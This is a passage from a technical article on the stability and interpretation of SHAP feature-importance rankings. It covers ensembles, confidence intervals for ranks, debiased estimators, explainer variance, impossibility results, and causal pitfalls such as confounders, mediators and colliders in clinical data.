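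If the ensemble is instead an average of independently trained models, the two recommendations are the same. As long as the members use the same background data and explain the same kind of output, such as log-odds, the averaged model's SHAP values are the averages of its members' values, just as a boosted model's are the sums of its trees' values. A hospital that needs both predictions and a ranking could therefore use the averaged model for its predictions, and the averaged SHAP values would describe exactly that model.

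Matijevic and Yau object to ensembles because the members use the predictors in different ways. Instead, they train a single network and penalize predictions that differ from those of networks fitted to resampled data. On the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance to the typical resampled prediction from 0.088 to 0.057. They compared this network's SHAP values with those of an ordinary network, but did not test whether retraining it on new samples would produce the same ranking. Stable predictions do not guarantee a stable ranking, because two models with nearly identical predictions can rank correlated predictors in opposite order, as happened with perimeter and area.

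### What averaging gives up

SHAP values averaged over refits do not accurately describe every model. If a doctor uses a model that relies on perimeter and ignores area, a ranking that treats the two as equally important is wrong for that model. To find out why the model gave a patient a high risk, the doctor needs that model's own SHAP values.

Averaging also cannot put equally important predictors in a reliable order. If two predictors are equally important over all refits, averaging more models shrinks the gap between them, but each new average is still equally likely to rank either one first, so the flip rate stays at 50 percent. If there is a small true difference, the order eventually becomes stable, but this can take many models. For the worst perimeter and the worst area, Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of 45 percent for single models, 45 percent for averages of ten and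 30 percent for averages of 25. (They report zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so each of those averages presumably contained the same ones.) Software will still list one predictor above the other, so the researcher has to state that they are tied.

Another drawback is that averaging can give more credit to predictors that have no effect of their own. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads simulated an outcome that depended on one predictor and added a second that was only correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the second predictor got 6.8 percent of the importance in a single tuned model, 7.4 percent in the average over seeds and 8.9 percent with DASH. At 0.95, its share with DASH was 17.3 percent. DASH leaves the real cause out of many of its trees, so those trees have to use the correlated predictor instead.

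Finally, an average doesn't show how much the rankings vary between models. Creatinine ranks 13th in the average over the 350 intensive care models and 14th in the best one, but neither ranking shows that some equally acceptable models rely on it heavily. The spread across models is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

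## Sampling error and confidence intervals for SHAP importance

The uncertainty in a SHAP ranking comes from the sample of cases explained as well as from refitting the model. Suppose a hospital trains a boosted model on 2,000 patients and averages the absolute SHAP values over 400 others. Age has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The usual standard error is $0.24/\sqrt{400} = 0.012$, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.276 to 0.324. This interval reflects only the variation from explaining another 400 patients with the same model. A model trained on other patients, or with another seed, might give age an importance of 0.20.

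The uncertainty has three sources:

| Source | What could have been different | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The people over whom the researcher averages | Explaining more people |
| Training | The training data and the seed, and so the fitted model | More training data or, for the seed, averaging over refits |
| Approximation | The subsets of predictors and the background cases that the program draws | More subsets and more background cases |

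Most published methods cover one or two of these.

### Intervals for places in a ranking

A ranking depends on the differences in importance between predictors, so separate intervals for each predictor are not enough. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, construct intervals for the ranks themselves. They keep the fitted model fixed and use exact TreeSHAP values, so their intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases.

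For every pair of predictors, they subtract one absolute SHAP value from the other within each case and run a paired t-test on the differences. Take the five patients from the section on rankings, for whom blood pressure had a mean absolute SHAP of 0.36 and kidney disease 0.32. The five differences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation 0.31, so

$$t = \frac{0.04}{0.31/\sqrt{5}} = 0.29$$

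which is far from significant. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the researcher would need about 170 patients for this difference to reach significance in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

The test results then limit each predictor's place. With $M$ predictors, the best possible place is 1 plus the number of predictors that proved more important, and the worst is $M$ minus the number that proved less important. Suppose that, among four predictors, the tests establish only that age is more important than glucose and income, and that blood pressure is more important than income:

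| Predictor | Proved more important | Proved less important | Interval for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Glucose | 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 |
| Income | 2 | 0 | 3 to 4 |

A paper that wants to name the two most important predictors should therefore list three candidates, because glucose could be second.

Thirty predictors require 870 one-sided tests, and some would be significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore adjust the p-values, for instance with Holm's procedure. It compares the smallest p-value with the permitted error rate divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the rate divided by one less than that number, and so on. The intervals are then simultaneous, meaning that they all contain their predictors' true places with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A predictor's true place is the one it would have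 if the same fitted model were explained on infinitely many cases.

In simulations, these intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100 percent of the time when the target was 90 percent, so they are wider than necessary. A simpler bootstrap resamples the cases, ranks the predictors each time, and takes the middle range of each predictor's ranks. Its intervals fell short of the target in some conditions.

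Neuhof and Benjamini also explained a single XGBoost model of bicycle rentals 1,000 times, each time with a different sample of 50 cases. One ranking of the predictors appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples, and another, which placed month and working day differently, appeared in 29.1 percent. The model explained 94 percent of the variance in the test data.

The t-tests can fail when a few cases have very large SHAP values. For example, one person in a hundred carries the mutation from the first section, so about 60 percent of samples of 50 people contain no carrier. Everyone in those samples has the same absolute SHAP value, 0.02, so the tests would indicate no uncertainty about the mutation's low importance.

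### Testing the order from the top

According to Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adjusting for every pair of predictors weakens the tests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of predictors. They instead test only the observed ranking. They first test whether the top-ranked predictor is truly more important than all the others, given that it ranked first. If it passes, they test the second predictor against those below it, and so on down the ranking until one fails. If $K$ predictors pass, the order of the top $K$ is correct with at least the chosen probability.

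When all importance scores have the same standard error, the test of whether the top-ranked predictor is truly first reduces to an ordinary two-sided test against the second-ranked predictor. Suppose the two scores are 0.36 and 0.32, each with a standard error of 0.02. The difference has a standard error of $0.02\sqrt{2} = 0.028$, so the p-value is 0.16 and first place is not established. The difference would have to be at least 0.055 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A second procedure tests whether the top $K$ predictors are the right set, in any order, for a $K$ chosen in advance.

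These tests assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. Mean absolute SHAP values computed from the same patients are often not independent. Among the five patients above, the one with the largest value for kidney disease has a small one for blood pressure. Treating the two means as independent would understate the variance of their difference by almost a fifth, whereas the paired test accounts for their correlation. Goldwasser and Hooker report that their procedures were still valid, and somewhat conservative, in their experiments.

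Like the rank intervals, these tests account for which cases were sampled but treat the model as fixed. Neuhof and Benjamini extend their method to variation from training by treating each refitted model, rather than each case, as one observation. They did this with permutation importance for random forests, each trained on 3,000 records of US defendants. However, the resulting intervals are for the average over refits, so fitting more models to the same records narrows them without adding information about the population.

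### Why the usual standard error misses the population value

Researchers often want to know a predictor's importance in the population, based on the true average outcomes instead of the fitted model. The same average and standard error as before are unsuitable for this purpose, because the fitted model is never exactly right and its errors carry over to the estimate.

Mean squared SHAP shows how. Let $\phi$ be a true SHAP value and $\phi + e$ the value from the fitted model. Then

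$$(\phi + e)^2 = \phi^2 + 2\phi e + e^2$$

The term $2\phi e$ can bias the estimate, however many cases the researcher explains. If the model has shrunk every SHAP value from 1 to 0.9, the estimate is 0.81 instead of 1. Statisticians call this a first-order bias because it is proportional to the error, not to its square.

More training data reduces the bias, but usually more slowly than it reduces the standard error. Suppose the bias shrinks with the cube root of the sample size and the standard error with the square root:

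| Cases | Bias | Standard error | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 |

With 1,000 cases, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true value about 11 percent of the time. With a million cases, it almost never would, because the interval shrinks faster than the bias. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the simple average works only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is generally impossible.

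### The debiased score

The remedy of Whitehouse and colleagues is to estimate the first-order bias and subtract it. Their target is the average of $|\phi|^p$ over the population, where $p = 2$ gives mean squared SHAP and $p = 1$ gives mean absolute SHAP. For two independent cases, with predictors $X$ and $X'$ and with $Y'$ as the outcome of the second, they compute

$$|\phi(X)|^p + \gamma(X)\,\bigl[\psi(X, X') - \phi(X)\bigr] + \alpha(X')\,\bigl[Y' - \mu(X')\bigr]$$

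Here $\mu$ is the fitted model and $\phi(X)$ is an estimate of the SHAP value. The term $\psi(X, X')$ is the predictor's Shapley value when $X'$ is the only background case, as in interventional TreeSHAP. Its average over many background cases is the SHAP value that the model implies.

The second term corrects errors in $\phi$. For $p = 2$, the factor $\gamma$ is $2\phi$. In the example with a true value of 1 and an estimate of 0.9, the naive score is 0.81. If $\psi$ averages 1, the correction adds $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The corrected score is 0.99, so the remaining error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

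But $\psi$ comes from the fitted model, which has errors too. The third term corrects for them by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Outcomes exist only for real people, while marginal SHAP also uses predictions for hybrids of two people, so the weight $\alpha$ contains a density ratio. This ratio compares how common a combination of predictor values would be among hybrids with how common it is among real people.

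Whitehouse and colleagues estimate $\phi$, $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ on separate data, then average the score over all pairs of cases. When $p \geq 2$, they prove that the result is approximately normally distributed around the true importance in large samples, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid. The error in $\phi$ now only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which flexible models can achieve under suitable conditions.

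### The kink at zero

Mean absolute SHAP is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Its slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so a small error near zero can give the correction the wrong sign. If the true SHAP value is 0.01 and the estimate is −0.01, the naive score of 0.01 happens to be right, but the correction subtracts 0.02 and makes it −0.01. Many people may have SHAP values close to zero, since a predictor often matters only for some of the population.

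Whitehouse and colleagues round off the kink by replacing $|\phi|$ with

$$|\phi|\,\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

where tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With $\beta = 50$, a SHAP value of 0.2 still counts as 0.2, but one of 0.01 counts as 0.005. If $\beta$ is too small, the rounding distorts too many values, and if it is too large, the kink effectively returns. When SHAP values do not pile up too densely near zero, $\beta$ should grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but more slowly than $n^{1/2}$. Ignoring constant factors, that means between 10 and 100 for 10,000 cases. The estimate of $\phi$ must also be more accurate than for mean squared SHAP. By the same rough calculation, its error must be below 0.03 instead of 0.1.

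### Assumptions and simulation results

The method requires that outcomes be bounded and that every combination of values marginal SHAP constructs be possible in reality. A dataset with height, weight and body mass index violates the second condition, as does one with sex and pregnancy.

The density ratio must not vary too much either. This condition rules out many datasets with correlated predictors, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. For two normally distributed predictors, the mean square of the ratio is finite only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. Real measurements have limits, so the mean square would be finite in practice, but a few patients with unusual combinations of values could still dominate the estimate. The interval is therefore least reliable when predictors are strongly correlated, which is also when the ranking is most doubtful.

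When a predictor has no importance, the variance in the formula is zero and the normal approximation fails. Setting a minimum variance keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

The simulations in the October 2026 version of the paper used five normally distributed predictors, between 500 and 20,000 cases, and neural networks instead of boosted trees. They measured how accurately each method learned the SHAP values of one predictor:

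| Method | Mean squared error, 500 cases | Mean squared error, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, half the data for each network | 1.745 | 0.288 |
| Debiased, all the data for both networks | 0.681 | 0.141 |

The two rows differ in both the correction and the amount of data each network received, so the correction does not account for the whole improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently helped, including when the use of data was the same. The simulations did not test how often the confidence intervals contain the true importance. The theory covers the sampling of cases and the first-order effect of errors in the fitted model, but its performance with boosted trees and a few thousand patients is unknown.

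### Intervals for predictive importance

Measuring importance by accuracy avoids the first-order bias. If the best possible prediction for a group of patients is 50 and the model predicts $50 + e$, the expected squared error rises by $e^2$. The increase has no term proportional to $e$, because accuracy barely changes near the best prediction.

In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng define a predictor's importance as its Shapley value in a game played by the predictors. The payoff of a set of predictors is the best accuracy that any model could achieve with them, measured for instance by AUC or the share of variance explained. Unlike SAGE, this measure requires fitting a new model for each subset of predictors.

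Their program draws subsets at random, with higher probability for very small and very large ones. It fits a model to each distinct subset and measures its accuracy on cases left out of the training. A weighted regression then turns the accuracies into Shapley values. The variance has two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{cases}} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Sigma_{\text{subsets}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of draws divided by the number of cases. The interval therefore covers the sampling of cases and the approximation from using only some subsets. It does not cover differences between training seeds separately. In theory, the effect of errors in the fitted models becomes negligible as the sample grows.

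Williamson and Feng tested the intervals with XGBoost on simulated data with 200 predictors. Three predictors affected the outcome, and four others were only correlated with those three. Coverage rose to the nominal 95 percent as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000 cases. Their test for zero importance, which requires splitting the data, almost always detected the three predictors that affected the outcome but often missed the four correlated ones.

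They also predicted deaths among 4,000 intensive care patients from 37 predictors, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. Each analysis needed only 119 of about 137 billion possible predictor subsets and took two hours. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two models' rankings was 0.71 with their method and 0.37 with mean absolute SHAP. If there were no ties, the models agreed on the order of 86 percent of predictor pairs with their method and 69 percent with mean absolute SHAP. Their method's confidence intervals were still wide, so the ranks of many predictors remained uncertain.

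The two models may have used the predictors differently, so the lower agreement for mean absolute SHAP does not mean its values were wrong.

### Bootstrap refits and the RoSHAP score

A more direct approach is to repeat the analysis on resampled data. *RoSHAP* draws cases with replacement, fits a new model and computes SHAP values for the cases that were not drawn. Repeating this many times gives each predictor a distribution of total absolute SHAP values. This distribution reflects variation in the choice of cases and in the part of training that depends on the data, but the paper leaves randomness in the model itself to future work.

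It then ranks the predictors by

$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the predictor gets no importance, $m$ is its median importance in the other runs, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all runs. Suppose two predictors are active in every run. One has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 50. The other has a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, so it scores 24 and ranks lower despite its higher typical importance. The score rewards stability as well as importance, and it is not a confidence interval.

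The paper tested this score on 600 simulated cases with 1,000 predictors, of which only ten were related to the outcome:

| Analysis | Real predictors in the top 12 | Lowest place of a real predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One XGBoost model | 5 | 670 |
| 10 bootstrap runs | 8 | 317 |
| 1,000 bootstrap runs | 8 | 85 |

The paper's text gives four for the single model, but its results table lists five. The single model gave no importance to the strongest predictor. Ten runs were a large improvement, although the weakest predictors needed many more.

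To justify using few runs, the paper argues that a predictor's total importance is approximately normal, so a median and a standard deviation are enough to describe it. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different cases vary independently, which is doubtful because all the cases in a run share one model. If two predictors are nearly identical, such as the perimeter and area of a tumour, the model from a given run may rely on either one for all patients. The distribution of a predictor's importance across runs could then have two peaks, with a median that hardly any model produces. The normal approximation also failed on gene data from 72 leukaemia patients, where a few patients dominated the variance.

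Bootstrapping does not remove the first-order bias. If every refitted model shrinks the SHAP values by 10 percent, the bootstrap distribution centres on the shrunken value. Its middle 95 percent shows how much the procedure varies, but may not contain the population importance.

### RuleSHAP and intervals for individual patients

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, replace the boosted model with RuleSHAP, a Bayesian regression designed for uncertainty estimates. It uses the original predictors plus many yes-or-no rules taken from a random forest, such as "over 50 with a body mass index above 30". The regression starts by assuming that most coefficients are close to zero. It produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, and each set gives every person a SHAP value for each predictor. The middle 95 percent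 of a person's values for a predictor form a credible interval.

Choosing rules and estimating their coefficients with the same outcomes would make the intervals too narrow, because the forest selects rules that happen to fit those outcomes. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore fit a first forest to the residuals of a linear regression, then grow the final forest on artificial outcomes drawn around the first forest's predictions, with a new draw for each tree. The intervals cover uncertainty about the coefficients and at least some of the uncertainty about the rules. They apply to RuleSHAP's own predictions, so researchers can't use them for an XGBoost model they have already fitted.

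Spadaccini and colleagues applied RuleSHAP to 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a Dutch study of health across ethnic groups. As a check, they added four columns of random numbers, and none had a significant SHAP value for cholesterol or blood pressure. The difference between men and women in the effect of age on cholesterol was largest above age 52. Being a smoker had no significant SHAP values, but the number of cigarettes per year did. These two predictors overlap, so the lack of significant values for being a smoker doesn't show that smoking is unrelated to these outcomes.

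In a simulation repeated 100 times at each of three sample sizes, RuleSHAP produced fewer significant values for irrelevant predictors and more for relevant ones than two other Bayesian methods. Because it is conservative, it failed to detect a predictor with a purely U-shaped effect in small samples. Fokkema presented the method at a conference in September 2026, and *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a news item from her research centre, RC Trust, describes it as still in development.

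### Repeated runs of the explainer

SHAP explanations can change even when the model and the person stay the same. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times on each fitted model, with 100 randomly drawn background cases per run. For a neural network fitted to Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and ten predictors, the top-ranked predictor for a borrower differed in 42.9 percent of the comparisons between two runs. Selecting more representative background cases reduced this to 32.0 percent. On two smaller datasets, the predictor that usually ranked first did so in about 96 to 97 percent of explanations. These rankings are for individual predictions, and a ranking averaged over thousands of borrowers would probably change less.

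This variation can come from the choice of subsets or the choice of background cases. TreeSHAP eliminates the first source because it does not sample subsets. In the credit example, that would probably have made little difference, because ten predictors have 1,024 subsets and Kernel SHAP was allowed to evaluate up to 1,024. Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation to the background cases, but Kernel SHAP hardly needed to sample subsets on this dataset. Interventional TreeSHAP with a new random background of 100 cases in each run would therefore keep most of the variation. With 16 predictors, as in another of their datasets, the same limit covers less than 2 percent of the subsets, so exact computation can reduce the variation more.

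When all borrowers are explained against the same 100 background cases, they share the noise from that sample, so averaging over more borrowers does not remove it. Using the full training set as background, or the path-dependent variant, removes this noise but does not reduce the uncertainty from training or from the selection of cases to explain.

For models without an exact algorithm for computing SHAP values, Goldwasser and Hooker propose sampling more subsets until the top $K$ predictors are established. Checking an ordinary test after every batch would produce too many false positives, so one of their algorithms uses a sequential test that remains valid when checked repeatedly.

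Summarising the background data by a few cluster averages also makes repeated runs more similar, but it changes what the SHAP values measure. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations based on these averages with ones based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, disagreement about the top three predictors exceeded their benchmark from randomised rankings in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent when the background was 100 randomly chosen cases.

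Which source causes more variation depends on the size of the dataset. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, retraining the model usually changed individual explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases. Rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two datasets with about 45,000 cases. In a clinical study with a few hundred patients, switching from Kernel SHAP to TreeSHAP would therefore probably leave most of the variation.

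## Proxy variables and why a SHAP value is not an effect

Readers may misinterpret a SHAP ranking even when it is averaged over many refits and reported with narrow intervals. Suppose a patient's high blood pressure has a SHAP value of +0.8. That value does not support the claim that the model's output would fall by 0.8 if the recorded pressure were normal, or that the patient's risk of stroke would fall if a doctor lowered the pressure, though some readers will conclude one or the other.

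### Height and slope

If a model has only one predictor, its SHAP value for a case is the prediction minus the average prediction. This measures how far the model's curve is above or below the average at that point, but doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling there. In the earlier linear model, the log-odds rise by 0.02 per mmHg and the average pressure is 130. A patient with a pressure of 130 has a SHAP value of 0, yet entering 110 instead would lower the output by 0.4. A very thin patient may get a positive SHAP value for body mass index because the model predicts a high risk for thin people, even though a higher index would lower the prediction.

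Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Take a patient with a pressure of 150, and suppose that a fifth of the background cases lie between 140 and 160, spread evenly around 150. Four invented models use only blood pressure, and all of them predict 5 at a pressure of 150:

| Predictions from 140 to 160 | Prediction everywhere else | Average prediction | SHAP value at 150 |
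|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 4 to 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fall from 6 to 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rise from 4 to 6 | 3.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Fall from 6 to 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 1 |

The SHAP value depends on what the model predicts for people with very different pressures. It is the same for a rising and a falling curve, so nobody can use it to tell them apart.

The theorem puts this in the language of hypothesis tests. A user sees the SHAP values for one case and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

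$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip does just as well, with 0.5 for each. The result covers SHAP and every other method whose values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction and which treats each part of an additive model separately. The theorem also requires background cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to take almost any shape. Bilodeau and colleagues had neural networks in mind and assume that the models can represent functions made of connected straight lines. Trees predict in steps, but the four models above work equally well with steps.

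This is a worst-case result, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average behavior. For curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the SHAP value at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. This range is correct if the background averages zero, but not for every background they allow. If $n = 2$ and every background case equals 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2 percent of the curves. In their experiments on eight real datasets, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying whether raising or lowering a predictor would increase the output. They tested only neural networks, so the error rate for boosted trees is unknown.

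For a single patient, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a predictor's value and running the model again instead. With a boosted model, this takes a fraction of a second.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that such tests judge SHAP on something it was never meant to measure. They agree that a SHAP value is a height, but note that a value of zero at one point does not mean that the predictor is unimportant everywhere. The SHAP values along a predictor's whole range form a curve, roughly what a dependence plot shows. Enouen and Liu prove that a user can answer every question about the model from these curves if and only if the model has no interactions.

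Enouen and Liu derive a practical check from this. If an additive model, such as an explainable boosting machine without pair terms, predicts as well as the boosted model, SHAP values for that dataset are generally trustworthy. But the check can give false reassurance, because they work with conditional SHAP, under which correlated predictors share credit even in an additive model. Another of their theorems shows that some additive models fail their condition for this reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly argues that attributions to single predictors fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated predictors.

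### Counterexamples from logic

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP with a logic-based definition of importance. Under this definition, a predictor is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of predictors whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other predictors take.

A tree with two splits is enough to make the two notions disagree. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use one with two yes-or-no predictors and explain the case in which both are 1. The table adds the SHAP values for the other three cases, assuming that all four are equally common:

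| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

In the first row, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees a prediction of 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, yet $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 0 and $x_2$ has one of 0.25. Adding $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out. The SHAP value of $x_2$ comes entirely from the order in which $x_2$ is added before $x_1$.

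Huang and Marques-Silva also construct a function of four yes-or-no predictors in which an irrelevant predictor has the largest SHAP value. The output is 1 if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and changing $x_4$ leaves it at 0. Yet the SHAP value of $x_4$ is 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

One objection is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things, so they need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that people have justified Shapley values by claiming that they measure a predictor's influence on the prediction, and that the counterexamples disprove this claim. This is a fair criticism of using one patient's SHAP values to decide which facts about the patient determine the prediction. But the counterexamples do not violate any Shapley axiom. In the tree, $x_2$ changes the prediction whenever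 $x_1 = 0$, so it is not a null player.

The counterexamples count less against a ranking, because a ranking averages over cases. Over the four cases in the table, mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_2$. The relevant predictor no longer looks useless, and ranking $x_2$ first is reasonable because it changes the prediction by 2 in half of the population.

It is also unclear how often such cases arise in practice. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes the problems as rather frequent in Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and output are all yes or no. However, the lower bounds Huang and Marques-Silva prove are tiny. For five yes-or-no predictors, they show only that at least 14 of the 4.3 billion possible functions give a relevant predictor a SHAP value of zero for some case. They call these bounds fairly loose, so the true number could be much higher.

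Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which equals 1 if the known predictors guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the first row of the table, this gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0. On ten tabular datasets, the average rank-biased overlap between the new rankings and ordinary SHAP rankings ranged from under 0.1 to 0.84. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the datasets at the upper end. For a regression, their method also requires a tolerance within which two predictions count as the same. With hundreds of trees, almost any change alters the output slightly, so a tolerance of zero could make nearly every predictor relevant.

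### Confounders

A SHAP value can describe a model perfectly without matching any causal effect of the predictor on the outcome. What it measures in that case depends on why the predictor is associated with the outcome.

A confounder affects both the predictor and the outcome:

$$\text{stained fingers} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{lung damage}$$

Cleaning the fingers would not help the lungs. Suppose that all three variables are standard normal, that lung damage equals the amount smoked, and that staining has a correlation of 0.8 with it. A linear model fitted to a very large sample would give these mean absolute SHAP values, using the marginal version:

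| Predictors in the model | Stained fingers | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Staining only | 0.64 | – |
| Staining and exact smoking | 0 | 0.80 |
| Staining and self-reported smoking | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the reported amount has a correlation of 0.8 with the true amount, and its errors are unrelated to the staining. The two predictors are then equally good clues to how much someone smokes, so each gets half the credit. The staining gets this credit despite having no effect, because the confounder is in the model but badly measured. Income recorded in broad bands or a diagnosis that doctors often miss can cause the same problem.

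When the confounder is measured exactly, boosted trees come close to the middle row. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) simulated an outcome that depended on two predictors, along with a third predictor that was only a noisy consequence of one of them. With XGBoost and 1,000 cases, the third predictor had a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.06, compared with 0.05 for pure noise and 2.3 for each real cause. With a random forest, its value was about 0.31, because in a forest it is often available for a split when the real cause is not.

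### Mediators

A mediator lies on the path from the predictor to the outcome:

$$\text{schooling} \rightarrow \text{occupation} \rightarrow \text{income}$$

If schooling raises income only through occupation, a model that includes occupation and has learned the true function gives schooling a marginal SHAP value of zero, even though schooling affects income.

Boosted trees often don't learn the true function. In another of Vannucci's simulations, $X_1$ affects three mediators, and the outcome depends only on those:

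$$X_j = 0.7X_1 + \text{noise} \quad (j = 2, 3, 4), \qquad Y = 3X_2 + 3X_3 + 3X_4 + \text{noise}$$

Vannucci fitted XGBoost with 50 trees of depth 4 to 1,000 cases and repeated this 500 times. On average, $X_1$ had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.07, compared with 2.79 for each mediator. With a random forest the figures were 1.60 and about 2.66.

$X_1$ gets this credit because it summarises the mediators. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.77, slightly higher than each mediator's 0.74, so the first tree will often split on it. Later trees have to correct the errors from this split, and 50 small trees correct them only partly. When Vannucci replaced the effect of $X_2$ with a squared term, $X_1$ became a worse summary and its importance fell to 0.18.

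The value of 1.07 matches neither the direct effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ nor the total effect. The direct effect is zero, because changing $X_1$ does nothing when the mediators are held fixed. The total effect, which lets the mediators change too, is a rise in $Y$ of $3 \times 3 \times 0.7 = 6.3$ for each unit of $X_1$, more than twice the effect of raising any one mediator. A SHAP ranking puts $X_1$ last, although it would be the best variable to intervene on.

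### Colliders

A collider is a common consequence of the predictor and the outcome. For example, an infection and a tumour can both raise a marker of inflammation in the blood:

$$\text{infection} \rightarrow \text{inflammation marker} \leftarrow \text{tumour activity}$$

Suppose infections are unrelated to tumours, and a model predicts tumour activity from the marker and infection. A high marker suggests an active tumour, unless the patient has an infection that accounts for it. If tumour activity and infection are independent standard normal variables, and the marker is their sum plus independent standard normal noise, the best prediction of tumour activity is half of (marker − infection). The mean absolute SHAP values are then 0.69 for the marker and 0.40 for infection.

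Infection gets substantial importance although it neither affects the tumour nor is associated with it. Its SHAP values are negative for patients with severe infections, and a careless reader might conclude that infections protect against cancer. If the researcher removed the marker from the model, infection would get zero importance.

A collider can distort the ranking without being in the model if it determines who enters the dataset. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 10 percent of people, and a hospital admits exactly those who have at least one. Among inpatients, 53 percent have the first condition. That share is 10 percent among inpatients with the second condition and 100 percent among those without it. In a model trained on inpatients, the second condition would therefore count as strong evidence against the first.

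Researchers therefore can't make a ranking causal just by adding more predictors. Adding a confounder helps, adding a mediator hides part of the effect, and adding a collider can create a false association. Researchers often can't tell from the data alone which of these a predictor is, because different causal diagrams can produce the same correlations.

### Treatments and tests in clinical data

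Medical records reflect patients' treatment as well as their illnesses. Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an additive boosted model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients directly to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Asthma would have a negative SHAP value in such a model, and that value would correctly describe the model and even the pattern of deaths at those hospitals. But if a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

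Insulin's SHAP values can have the wrong sign for a similar reason. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on the data of one patient with type 1 diabetes. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but patients inject it at meals, which raise glucose. In one network, SHAP values showed insulin raising the predicted glucose. The other network first converted meals and insulin doses into their expected course in the body, and its SHAP values had the right signs.

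The two networks predicted glucose half an hour ahead almost equally well, with typical errors of 21.4 mg/dl for the one with the wrong sign and 21.7 mg/dl for the other. Prendin and colleagues then used each network to recommend extra insulin in simulations of five periods after meals. The network with the wrong sign never recommended any, and glucose stayed in the healthy range 61 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the other network. The test is very small, but it shows how a good forecast can lead to bad treatment. SHAP was useful here because Prendin and colleagues already knew what insulin does and could recognise the error.

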